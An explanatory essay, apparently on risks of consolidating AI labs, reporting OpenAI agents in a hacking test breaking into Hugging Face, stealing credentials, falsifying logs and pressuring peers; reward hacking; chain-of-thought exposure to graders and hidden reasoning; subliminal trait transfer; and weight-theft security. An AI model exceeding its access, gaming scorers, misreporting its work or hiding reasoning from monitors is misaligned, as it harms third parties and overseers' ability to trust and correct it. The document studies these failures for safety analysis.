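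*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents needed only about four hours to find a way to work out the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that an automatic scorer would read their logs and reject any flag obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents spent the next few days trying to fool this scorer. Some hoped to find clues about it on Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and early the next day it found a way to make the company's servers disclose files.

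Hundreds of agents then dropped other work to join in. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, and METR could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. METR reached a different conclusion about their main motive after using a model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or other agents' work was the main motive for about 30%. METR did not check these labels closely and thought that the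 two motives often overlapped. Neither account suggests that the agents wanted to damage Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents expected. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out on the first evening. Instead, the whole group spent days trying to get around the check, and having 1,200 agents on the board did not correct the mistake.

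### Why the copies chose alike

METR estimated that about 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never intended to release. The other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to the public.

A model's weights determine how likely it is to give each possible response to a given input. Two copies have the same weights, so they differ only in what they have read so far and in the randomness of picking each next word. If both face an impossible task with the same tools, both are likely to look for the same workaround. The decisions of 700 copies are therefore more like one person's decision sampled 700 times than like the decisions of 700 burglars with different characters and upbringings.

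In survey statistics, if *n* members of a group each make a yes-or-no choice, and any two choices have a correlation of ρ, the group provides as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent members. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. If ρ were only 0.01, they would count as about 84 independent agents, falling to about ten at 0.1 and two at 0.5. Nobody has measured ρ for these agents, but even a small value would remove most of the safety that so many agents seem to provide.

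Some agents made the same choices without communicating. One group set up a message board about five hours before an agent that didn't know about it started the main one. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. The agents also understood terse messages that baffled METR's researchers, possibly because sender and reader were versions of the same model working on similar problems.

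Agents also influenced each other directly. A single agent sent roughly a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active. Another knew that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents joined the attack, but that figure combines the effects of shared weights, similar tasks and pressure from other agents, so it doesn't measure how much the weights contributed.

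The figures for a second model weakly suggest that a different model would have been harder to recruit, even one from the same company. A search for agents that had used the main board found 1,074 copies of the internal model and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol made up about 10% of these agents but only about 5% of the attackers. On those figures, about 62% of the internal model's copies joined the attack, compared with about 29% of Sol's. This comparison is fragile because the 5% is a rounded estimate that Greenblatt describes as a share of activity, and because Sol's copies may have been on the board at different times.

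### The 500 that did not join

About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board did not take part in the attack, but many of them may never have had to choose whether to join. According to METR's figures, over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined, so at most about 50 of them stayed out. The other 450 or so non-participants had left before the attack or had not been on the board for long when it began. The number of non-participants is therefore not good evidence that two in five copies had scruples.

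METR quotes one clear refusal, by an agent that recognised the attack as malicious and decided to keep away from it. Another agent kept using stolen credentials but would not reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking people into giving access). The objecting agent signed itself 38148C, the name used by the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers. The copies did have some ethical limits, but these seldom stopped the attack and were sometimes inconsistent.

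None of the agents told a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered reporting what was happening. One decided that reporting was not its task, and others saw no way to report and did not look for one. A clear reporting channel might have helped, although agents that thought of the board as their team might not have used it.

Small differences between copies helped the attackers much more than they helped Hugging Face. Only one agent had to find a way in, because it could post the method for hundreds of others to use. The agent that refused changed only its own behaviour. Many copies of a model could check one another only if refusals spread as easily as discoveries.

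### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI gives the following dates, most of which METR had no mandate to verify.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and getting forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to ExploitGym agents and their message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
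| 4–6 July | Agents overload the software server; OpenAI finds that they had taken administrator control of it, and makes repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | A new alert reveals agents attacking OpenAI's own systems |
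| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Lack of information does not explain all the missed alerts. On 27 June the responders knew about the message board and the test behind it. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the board's significance, even after the server failed in July. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests. Within two days, the agents had a new board and a new route to the internet.

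In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But according to the technical report, the alert of 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems that was not part of the chain of events leading to Hugging Face. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them while responding to the intrusion (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI thus identified its own agents as the intruders a week after Hugging Face had shut them out, and only because the two companies shared their findings.

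### Which of these checks would survive a merger

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to stop the attack and to make it public. None of OpenAI's rivals did either. Hugging Face does not run a frontier AI project, so a merger of the leading laboratories would leave it in place. In that respect, a consolidated project would have done no worse than OpenAI did.

But an outside victim can only raise the alarm about an attack that reaches it. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, starting on 9 July, and the alert that started OpenAI's main response came ten days later. A consolidated project would keep most of the country's advanced models and chips on its own sites, where its staff might be the only people able to see such an attack. The government could also classify an incident, leaving a victim unable to learn or say who was responsible. And if agents from a state project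 broke into a foreign company, that company's government might think the state had attacked deliberately.

METR and Redwood investigated only after the event, at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, and the agreed scope excluded the company's safeguards and its response. METR thought that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any noted in the text, and it praised OpenAI's openness. The first two visits relied on about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later calculated held only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. METR asked for more, and on the third visit it received about 1,200 transcripts, some of which it had seen before. It learned only then that some agents had falsified entries in their own logs. The falsified entries, which METR found in about 7% of the transcripts,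 were all small and obvious tests.

A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American transport accidents, and wanted the law to require this if necessary. Such a law could cover a consolidated project as well as a private company. Without it, the director of a secret state project would have less reason than OpenAI to invite outside investigators, since no customers or competitors would be watching.

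Outside investigators also need a model they can trust, and rival laboratories could have helped provide one. METR had far too much material for people to read, so it relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents often accepted the attackers' view of their own behaviour. METR did not catch Sol lying, but it could not rule out that Sol had misled it. Hugging Face used its own open-source models to reconstruct the attack. Investigators of a consolidated project could also use open-source models, but if the project had absorbed every leading laboratory, those models might be much weaker than the agents under investigation.

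Separate laboratories also made it easier for OpenAI to stop, because other companies' models remained available. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family, and pauses in other training followed. The head of a consolidated project might have had to choose between keeping a dangerous family of models running and halting the country's main AI effort.

### Similar failures at rival laboratories

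Other laboratories had trouble with their agents that summer too. According to METR, Anthropic had reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR had itself documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gave this as the background to METR's call for companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst. METR notes in its report that improvised message boards had also appeared in incidents with agents from companies other than OpenAI.

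Meta and Google also disclosed incidents, and both cited tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. A mistake in a contractor's test environment can affect every client that uses that environment. This would be a common-cause failure, like the loss of the generators at Fukushima, and it could happen even if the companies never merged.

OpenAI ran ExploitGym in its own research environment, so Irregular's tests do not explain the Hugging Face intrusion. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI also said other incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute were separate from this one. It is unclear whether Anthropic's incidents were connected to Irregular. If they were, three of the country's leading laboratories depended on the same outside firm to keep dangerous tests contained.

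If they did not, the way the laboratories train their models may still be a deeper shared cause. An agent that gets the right result by cheating earns the same reward as an honest one unless someone notices. AI researchers call such cheating reward hacking, and OpenAI wrote that it occurs in all current frontier language models. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to read the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made it more likely to cheat again. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common during the training runs that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

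OpenAI regards the intrusion as an outlier that happened only because impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents coincided. In early experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI gives to customers' agents cut those agents' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. That is encouraging for customers, but laboratories deliberately remove many safeguards when they test how dangerous a model is. Any company that runs ExploitGym would also give its models the impossible tasks, so a faulty public test, like a shared contractor, could cause the same failure at several companies.

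One laboratory's failure was enough to harm Hugging Face, so a consolidated project with careful staff might be better at avoiding this kind of accident. Companies that share a testing contractor can hire different firms, which is easier than fixing a habit of cheating that their models share. A consolidated project could also hire two contractors, but both would be testing models from the same lineage.

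## One training pipeline: an error that reached three Claude models

METR could study the motives of OpenAI's agents mainly because the agents had written down their reasoning. A small mistake in a training pipeline can spoil that kind of evidence for every model trained in it. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed such a mistake, which had affected Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Like a consolidated project, Anthropic trains all its own models, so the case gives some idea of how many models one fault can affect.

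### Why graders should not read the chain of thought

Reinforcement learning is the part of training that relies on reward code, and an episode is one scored attempt at a task.

Suppose a model cannot fix a program, decides to rewrite the failing tests instead, and writes this plan in its chain of thought. The grader reads the plan and gives the attempt a low score. The model could raise its score by no longer cheating, or by still cheating but leaving the plan out of its reasoning. Training would reward either change, and someone who later reads the reasoning may not be able to tell which one happened.

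*CoT Monitoring* (CoT means "chain of thought"), an OpenAI paper from March 2025, illustrates what developers stand to lose. OpenAI monitored a frontier model during training and found cheats and faulty environments that it could patch during the run. GPT-4o, a much less capable model, could monitor it effectively. A weaker model has far less evidence to work from if the model it monitors stops writing down its plans.

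Anthropic knew of this danger well before the error came to light. After a 2025 safety review with METR, it changed its training to make its models' reasoning easier to monitor. In a December 2025 addition to its Claude Opus 4.5 report, Anthropic (2025) confirmed that it was still avoiding training on the chain of thought.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) reports that a technical error let reward code see the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes all involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of STEM problems. The same error had also affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

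Exposure does not always influence the score. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total gives the same score whatever the model was thinking. But in some cases the reward code included preference models, AI models trained to judge which answers people would prefer. A preference model that reads an admission of cheating could well mark the attempt down, even if it is only meant to judge whether the model did the task properly.

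In section 5.2.3 of the update, Anthropic disclosed the error but did not explain how the company discovered it. Anthropic also removed some text from the end of that passage to protect its intellectual property. It revised the update three days later but did not change the account of the error.

Anthropic was unsure how much the error had changed the finished model, but thought it could plausibly have made Mythos Preview better at reasoning without writing the steps down, or at keeping secrets. SHADE-Arena tests secret-keeping by giving a model a hidden side task to complete without alerting a monitor. In transcripts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. The error is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because Opus 4.6 was trained with the same error and almost always failed the test, and because Mythos Preview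 is a much more capable model.

In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This suggests that the model was not encoding hidden information in its choice of words, at least in mathematics. But the test cannot show whether the model left thoughts out of its written reasoning, which is the main worry when a grader has been reading that reasoning.

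Anthropic concluded that there was a low risk that training had distorted its safety tests. It rated the overall risk from the model's misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It acknowledged several errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said that this standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

### Redwood's criticism

The sharpest criticism came from Redwood Research, whose chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, later took part in the Hugging Face investigation. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* objected mainly that Anthropic had made this kind of mistake before. An earlier technical error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Before that, graders had seen Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently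 because Anthropic had not decided whether avoiding this was a priority. Redwood argued that Anthropic should have reworked its procedures after the first technical error.

Redwood thought that someone could probably have caught the larger fault by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,200. The smaller fault would have been much harder to find. At a rate of 0.01%, a sample of 100 has only a 1% chance of including a faulty episode, and an inspector would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding one.

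Such an inspector would also have to know that exposed reasoning counted as a fault, and would need samples from every kind of environment used in the final training run. Redwood also suggested an automatic test that changes only the chain of thought in a recorded attempt, reruns the grader and checks whether the score changes. It estimated that noticing the fault in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken someone a few hours, and that one person could have built a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training in a couple of weeks.

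Redwood guessed that the error happened because many groups inside Anthropic were building training environments in parallel, any of them could expose the chain of thought by mistake, and nobody was responsible for checking them all. It called this wild speculation. If the guess is right, a merger would not remove the problem, because a consolidated project would have even more groups building environments for the same models.

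Redwood did not regard the error as typical of Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic's safety case for Mythos Preview relied little on the chain of thought, and Redwood thought the company took more care with the measures it did rely on. Greenblatt suspected that Claude models wrote down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models did, but he did not think these accidents were the main reason. Claude models sometimes reason in the answer itself, which graders are supposed to read, so the pressure from grading answers may spread to the chain of thought.

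### OpenAI had made the same kind of mistake

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own models' reasoning away from graders. But OpenAI later built a system to detect such exposure automatically, scanned its past training runs and found that graders had seen the chain of thought in several of them. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined these findings, which OpenAI had shared with Redwood before publication. Google appears not to have reported a similar error, but it may not have looked for one or may not have published what it found.

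| Model | Exposure of the chain of thought to graders |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Exposed; no clear policy against it |
| Claude Opus 4.6, earlier error | Under 0.01% of samples |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, later error | Same fault as Mythos Preview |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% of episodes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% of episodes |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% of episodes |
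| GPT-5.4 Thinking (OpenAI) | 1.5% of attempts |

The figure for Opus 4.7, a model released soon after Mythos Preview, comes from *Opus 4.7 Part 1* by the blogger thezvi. He also lists "4.5" among the affected models, but Anthropic's update does not. If he is right, Anthropic gave its assurance about Opus 4.5 without knowing that the pipeline was breaking the rule. The figure for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes from a summary, on the investment site Webull, of Anthropic's August report. So the fault, or something very like it, affected more than the three models Anthropic named in April.

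OpenAI argued that its own error had done little damage. Letting graders see the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on their scores, and a general measure of how well monitors could read the models stayed fairly steady during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the fault, and the model's score on that measure did not change. OpenAI did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood mostly agreed that the damage was small, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had.

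The remaining concern was that training might have suppressed rare statements. Redwood imagined a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the exposed attempts, or about 15 in every million attempts overall. If graders marked down only those attempts, the model might learn to stop mentioning the desire while its reasoning stayed readable on every other subject, and a general measure of readability would not detect the change. Redwood put the chance that OpenAI's error had suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%. Public evidence could not rule it out, partly because the amount of training involved is a commercial secret.

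Anthropic and OpenAI have separate pipelines, and both let graders read material they were not supposed to see. This makes it harder to argue that three laboratories would have avoided the fault. Separate pipelines did limit each error's spread, since Anthropic's bug could not reach a model that OpenAI trained. But no rival found either error, and it is hard to see how one could have, because the evidence was in private training records.

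### Judging a new model by its predecessors

A shared pipeline can weaken the safety assessment as well as the models. Anthropic based part of its case for Mythos Preview on the record of earlier Claude models. It reasoned that those models were not capable enough to hide dangerous goals across a very large number of uses, so people would have seen warning signs if the models had such goals. Nobody had seen any, so Anthropic concluded that the pipeline, which was similar to the one used for Mythos Preview, probably does not tend to produce models with dangerous goals.

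That argument is reasonable, but it depends on warning signs being visible. If a pipeline fault trained earlier models to leave incriminating thoughts out of their reasoning, their clean records would be less reassuring, and the same fault might have affected the new model.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pipeline gives every model a dangerous hidden goal, and that any one model with the goal would show signs of it 90% of the time. If three predecessors have clean records and the signs would have appeared independently, the chance of a hidden goal falls to about 0.01%. If there is also a 20% chance that a shared fault hid the signs in all three, it falls only to 2.2%, which is about 200 times as high. Ten more clean records from the same pipeline would barely change that figure, while a single clean record from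 a model without the fault would, on its own, leave a 1.1% chance.

The blind spot was narrower than that, because warning signs can also appear in a model's actions, and Anthropic had done some work on recent models' internal activity. Anthropic ranked the record of earlier models last of its three arguments about training, and gave it less weight than in previous reports because Mythos Preview was a large step up in capability. It also said it had little confidence that any frontier model would give a complete account of its reasoning.

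But Anthropic has judged one Claude model by another in other cases too. Anthropic (2025) wrote its first risk report of this kind about Opus 4 and extended the conclusion to Opus 4.1. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 based its assessment partly on the assessment of Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Graders had seen some of the reasoning of both Opus 4 and Fable 5.

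Claude models have also reviewed Anthropic's assessments. According to thezvi, Mythos Preview found the Opus 4.7 assessment fair, if mild in places. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a Claude model acknowledged its conflict of interest, then criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. The model said that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some tests had leaked into the training data. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair. A model from the same family can evidently find faults in the documents it reads, but it may not notice a fault it shares with the model under review.

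### How a trait can pass through training data

Fixing the reward code would not necessarily remove the error's effects from later models. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned to imitate transcripts from earlier Claude models. Those models had learned from older ones, going back to some whose training had given them a reason to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also selected some of these transcripts using filters that could read the chain of thought. If a filter discards transcripts whose reasoning looks bad, the next model can learn to produce reasoning that looks good, even if no grader ever scores that reasoning.

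OpenAI also sometimes trains models on the output of their predecessors. Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's findings, thought this inheritance could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

A model can even pick up traits that nobody can see in the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers made up entirely of numbers in the required format, and trained a second model, the student, on 10,000 of these. Both models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction had no such effect.

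The researchers repeated the experiment with a more worrying trait, using a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They had it produce numbers and removed those with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers, some recommending violence, to almost 10% of a set of ordinary questions, while the original model gave no misaligned answers.

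The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student had different base models, meaning the networks that developers start from before more specialised training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, but they reportedly began from the same initial weights. The numbers therefore seem to carry a pattern that affects only a closely related network. A human reader or a filter for suspicious content has little chance of spotting it.

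Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason for this. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights change by a small amount *d*. For a given input, let *J* be the matrix of how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The dot product of this direction and *d* is *d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd*, which equals |*Jd*|² and so is never negative. The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. If the two networks start with different weights, the difference between their outputs is no longer *Jd*, and the guarantee no longer holds.

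The proof covers one small training step, but real training takes many. Schrodi and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) that the effect is fragile and that rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. They traced much of it to a few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different words or numbers. Developers who mix data from many sources may therefore see a much weaker effect than the owl experiment suggests.

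thezvi attributes part of Mythos Preview's ability to its greater size, and a larger network would normally need a new base model. If Mythos Preview doesn't share a base model with Opus 4.6, hidden signals from Opus 4.6 would probably have had little effect on it. It could still have learned to leave certain subjects out of its reasoning by copying transcripts that left them out, since ordinary imitation doesn't need a shared base model.

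A consolidated project might well build all its specialised models from one base model to save compute, which would make it more exposed to hidden transfer. A trait in the model that writes the training data could then spread to the models that write code and the models that monitor them. Rival laboratories with separate base models would have some protection, even if they trained on each other's output.

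### One pipeline to repair

The strongest argument for a single pipeline is that a fault has to be found and fixed only once. Once OpenAI had built its detector, it could scan all its past runs and protect its later models. Webull reported that Anthropic's new controls are meant to reduce exposure to less than 0.1% of episodes. In a consolidated project, controls like these would cover every advanced model in the country. Three separate laboratories each have their own pipeline to repair, and one that has not looked for the fault may still have it.

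Suppose each of three laboratories has a 30% chance of finding such a fault in its own pipeline in a given year. If they keep their findings to themselves, the chance that all three pipelines are repaired within the year is 2.7%, compared with 30% for a single project that looks equally hard. If the first laboratory to find the fault warns the others, and they can then find it quickly, the chance rises to about 66%. Anthropic and OpenAI both published their errors, though it is unclear whether Anthropic's disclosure prompted OpenAI's search. A consolidated project could close much of the gap by having several teams inspect its pipeline in different ways.

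Anthropic's record gives mixed support to the case for one pipeline. In checks before training, it found and fixed many faulty environments, and while training Mythos 5 it caught a data error that was directly teaching the model some bad behaviours. But if Webull's figures are right, graders still saw the reasoning of models that Anthropic trained after the April disclosure of that problem.

Fixing the code also leaves the old transcripts in place. A project that records which model wrote each piece of training data can discard the affected models' output. If all its recent models were affected, it would have to use material from older and weaker models, or pay people to write more.

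## One weight store: spies at Los Alamos and the theft of model weights

Aschenbrenner argued that only a state could protect model weights from Chinese intelligence. The Manhattan Project, which the U.S.-China Commission took as its model, had that kind of protection, since the Army ran it and its staff worked under wartime secrecy. German and Japanese spies never infiltrated the project, but Soviet spies got into Los Alamos (the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb) and several other sites, according to the US Energy Department's history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI, 1995).

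### What Fuchs and Hall gave the Soviet Union

The first leak came from London in the autumn of 1941, before the Manhattan Project existed. A Soviet source, probably the civil servant John Cairncross, passed on a British committee's finding that an atomic bomb was feasible. The Soviet government did nothing with it at first, according to the historian David Holloway in *David Holloway’s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap.

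Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941 and began passing on British atomic research. In 1944 he joined the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos. One of his most valuable reports from there explained that plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, so a bomb that fired one piece of plutonium into another would start to react too early and blow itself apart. The solution was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides at once. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to test, and Holloway said spontaneous splitting was totally new to them.

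Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. He also gave sketches of it to his courier, Harry Gold, according to *Spies*, a history page from Los Alamos. In its digest of Holloway's book, Carnegie Corporation (1995) likewise credits Fuchs with supplying the key information on implosion.

Theodore Hall, an American physicist, was 19 when he contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944. He passed on material about implosion and other parts of the design. It was less detailed than Fuchs's, but OSTI calls it an important supplement and confirmation. Neither man knew the other was spying, so they were unlikely to tell the same lie, and Moscow could use each man's reports to check the other's.

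### Why compartments did not stop Fuchs

Under Los Alamos's compartmentalization policy, employees saw only the information they needed for their own tasks. But Carr (2020) explains in *Oscar Seborer* that the policy applied in full only to people outside the scientific staff. Fuchs, a senior theorist, attended technical meetings that brought several divisions together, and he knew something about the work of every major part of the laboratory. He had earlier helped design the control system for a uranium enrichment plant, so he understood both how to build a bomb and how to make the material for it.

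Two other spies at Los Alamos, the machinist David Greenglass and the technician Oscar Seborer, had much narrower access. Carr thinks Seborer could have revealed the design of the bomb's detonating circuit but little about its physics, and nothing about making uranium or plutonium fuel. Carr infers this from Seborer's jobs, since nobody has found a record of what he took. If Carr is right, compartments limited the damage technicians could do. The laboratory could hardly have imposed the same limits on its scientists, who had to make the explosives, electronics and metal parts of one device work together.

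The other security measures did no better against the spies at Los Alamos. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had his officers listen to telephone calls and read mail, but they caught none of the spies there (Wellerstein 2015, *Why spy?*). Investigators caught or removed suspected informants at Berkeley and Chicago. But the Los Alamos spies were mostly volunteers who acted out of political conviction while doing their normal jobs, and OSTI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could have kept all such people out.

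Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers had decrypted Soviet cables that pointed to him. By then the Soviet Union had tested its bomb. The Army withdrew Hall's security clearance in 1946 because of his left-wing reading and a relative's joke about sending her a bomb for Guy Fawkes Day. The FBI learned of his spying only in the early 1950s, and the government did not prosecute him because it wanted to avoid revealing in court that it could read the cables. Historians publicly identified Seborer only in 2019.

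A consolidated AGI project would have its own equivalent of Fuchs's meetings. Its senior researchers would know the training methods of all the merged companies, so one disloyal researcher could reveal far more than an employee of any single company can today. The weights are easier to compartmentalize, because researchers can use a model, and even run many kinds of experiments on it, without holding a copy, and no one could memorize a file that large.

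### How much time the theft saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The device was almost identical in design to the one the Americans had tested four years earlier. Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviets vary widely. OSTI puts it at probably 12–18 months or more, while the Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. A veteran of Los Alamos, writing for the Hoover Institution, guessed three years or perhaps twenty.

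Wellerstein doubts that anyone can calculate the figure, because Soviet scientists repeated the American work themselves. Yulii Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, could not be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable, so his team checked all of it. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist and Fuchs's former mentor, gave this explanation in his 1995 review of Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books.

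The lower estimates seem more plausible, because designing the bomb was not the slowest step. Holloway said that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, first promised a bomb for 1947 and missed the date. The Soviet Union was short of uranium and had to shut its first plutonium reactor for a year. Kurchatov estimated that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year in building an experimental reactor, close to the time some historians think all the spies together saved. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, most of them in mining and construction.

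Stolen weights would save a thief more work than Fuchs's drawings did, because they are a finished product and the thief can check that they work by running them. A country that stole a model but had few chips could run only a few copies, much as Kurchatov was limited by his supply of uranium. The weights also wouldn't include instructions for building the next model. Soviet scientists faced a similar problem with the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs reported on an early meeting about it, but the ideas put forward there turned out to be misleading, and the Soviets had to find their own design. A stolen model might help the thief build the next one, however, if it is good at AI research.

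### Three ways to attack a weight store

An intruder who reaches the weights can copy, alter or destroy them. A merger changes each of these risks differently.

| Attack | What the attacker needs for the worst outcome | Likely effect of a merger |
|---|---|---|
| Theft: copying the weights | One success against any laboratory with a dangerous model | Helps, unless the merged project is much easier or more tempting to rob |
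| Tampering: secretly changing the weights, or the data or code behind them | One success that nobody notices | Fewer ways in, but no untouched model to compare |
| Sabotage: destroying or disabling the weights or the machines that run them | Success against every capable laboratory | Makes it worse, because there is only one target |

If the risk of theft at each of three independent laboratories is 0.1, the figure used earlier, a single project is safer as long as its own risk is below 0.271. If half of each laboratory's risk comes from shared causes, that threshold falls to 0.185. A merged project could therefore be considerably easier to rob than any one of the laboratories and still lower the overall risk of theft.

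But the calculation assumes that all three laboratories have something equally worth stealing. If one is far ahead, a foreign government will mainly want that laboratory's model, and the probability of that model being stolen is about 0.1 before any merger. Merging then helps only if it improves security at the leading laboratory. Rival laboratories are useful for checking each other's models when those models are close in ability, as Elara-3 was to Agent-4 in the AI Futures Project's scenario, but each laboratory then also gives a thief another way to get a dangerous model.

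### What it takes to keep weights from a state

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels (SLs), each by the strongest attacker it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker that the defences should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, days, up to $1,000 |
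| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues also listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine classes. These range from running unauthorised code and stealing passwords to bribing staff, breaking into buildings and interfering with equipment before it is delivered. They advised laboratories to keep the weights on a small number of closely watched systems and to give fewer people access, which a company can do without merging with anyone. They thought SL5 was out of reach in 2024 and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

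In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protection for the weights of Claude Opus 4. One measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, copying them out would take a long time, and staff would have more chance to notice. Anthropic designed the stronger protection to stop criminals and most other attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state agencies that single the company out. An insider spying for a state, as Fuchs did, would fall into both of those groups. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for defence and intelligence agencies to work with the government's standards institute on new technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

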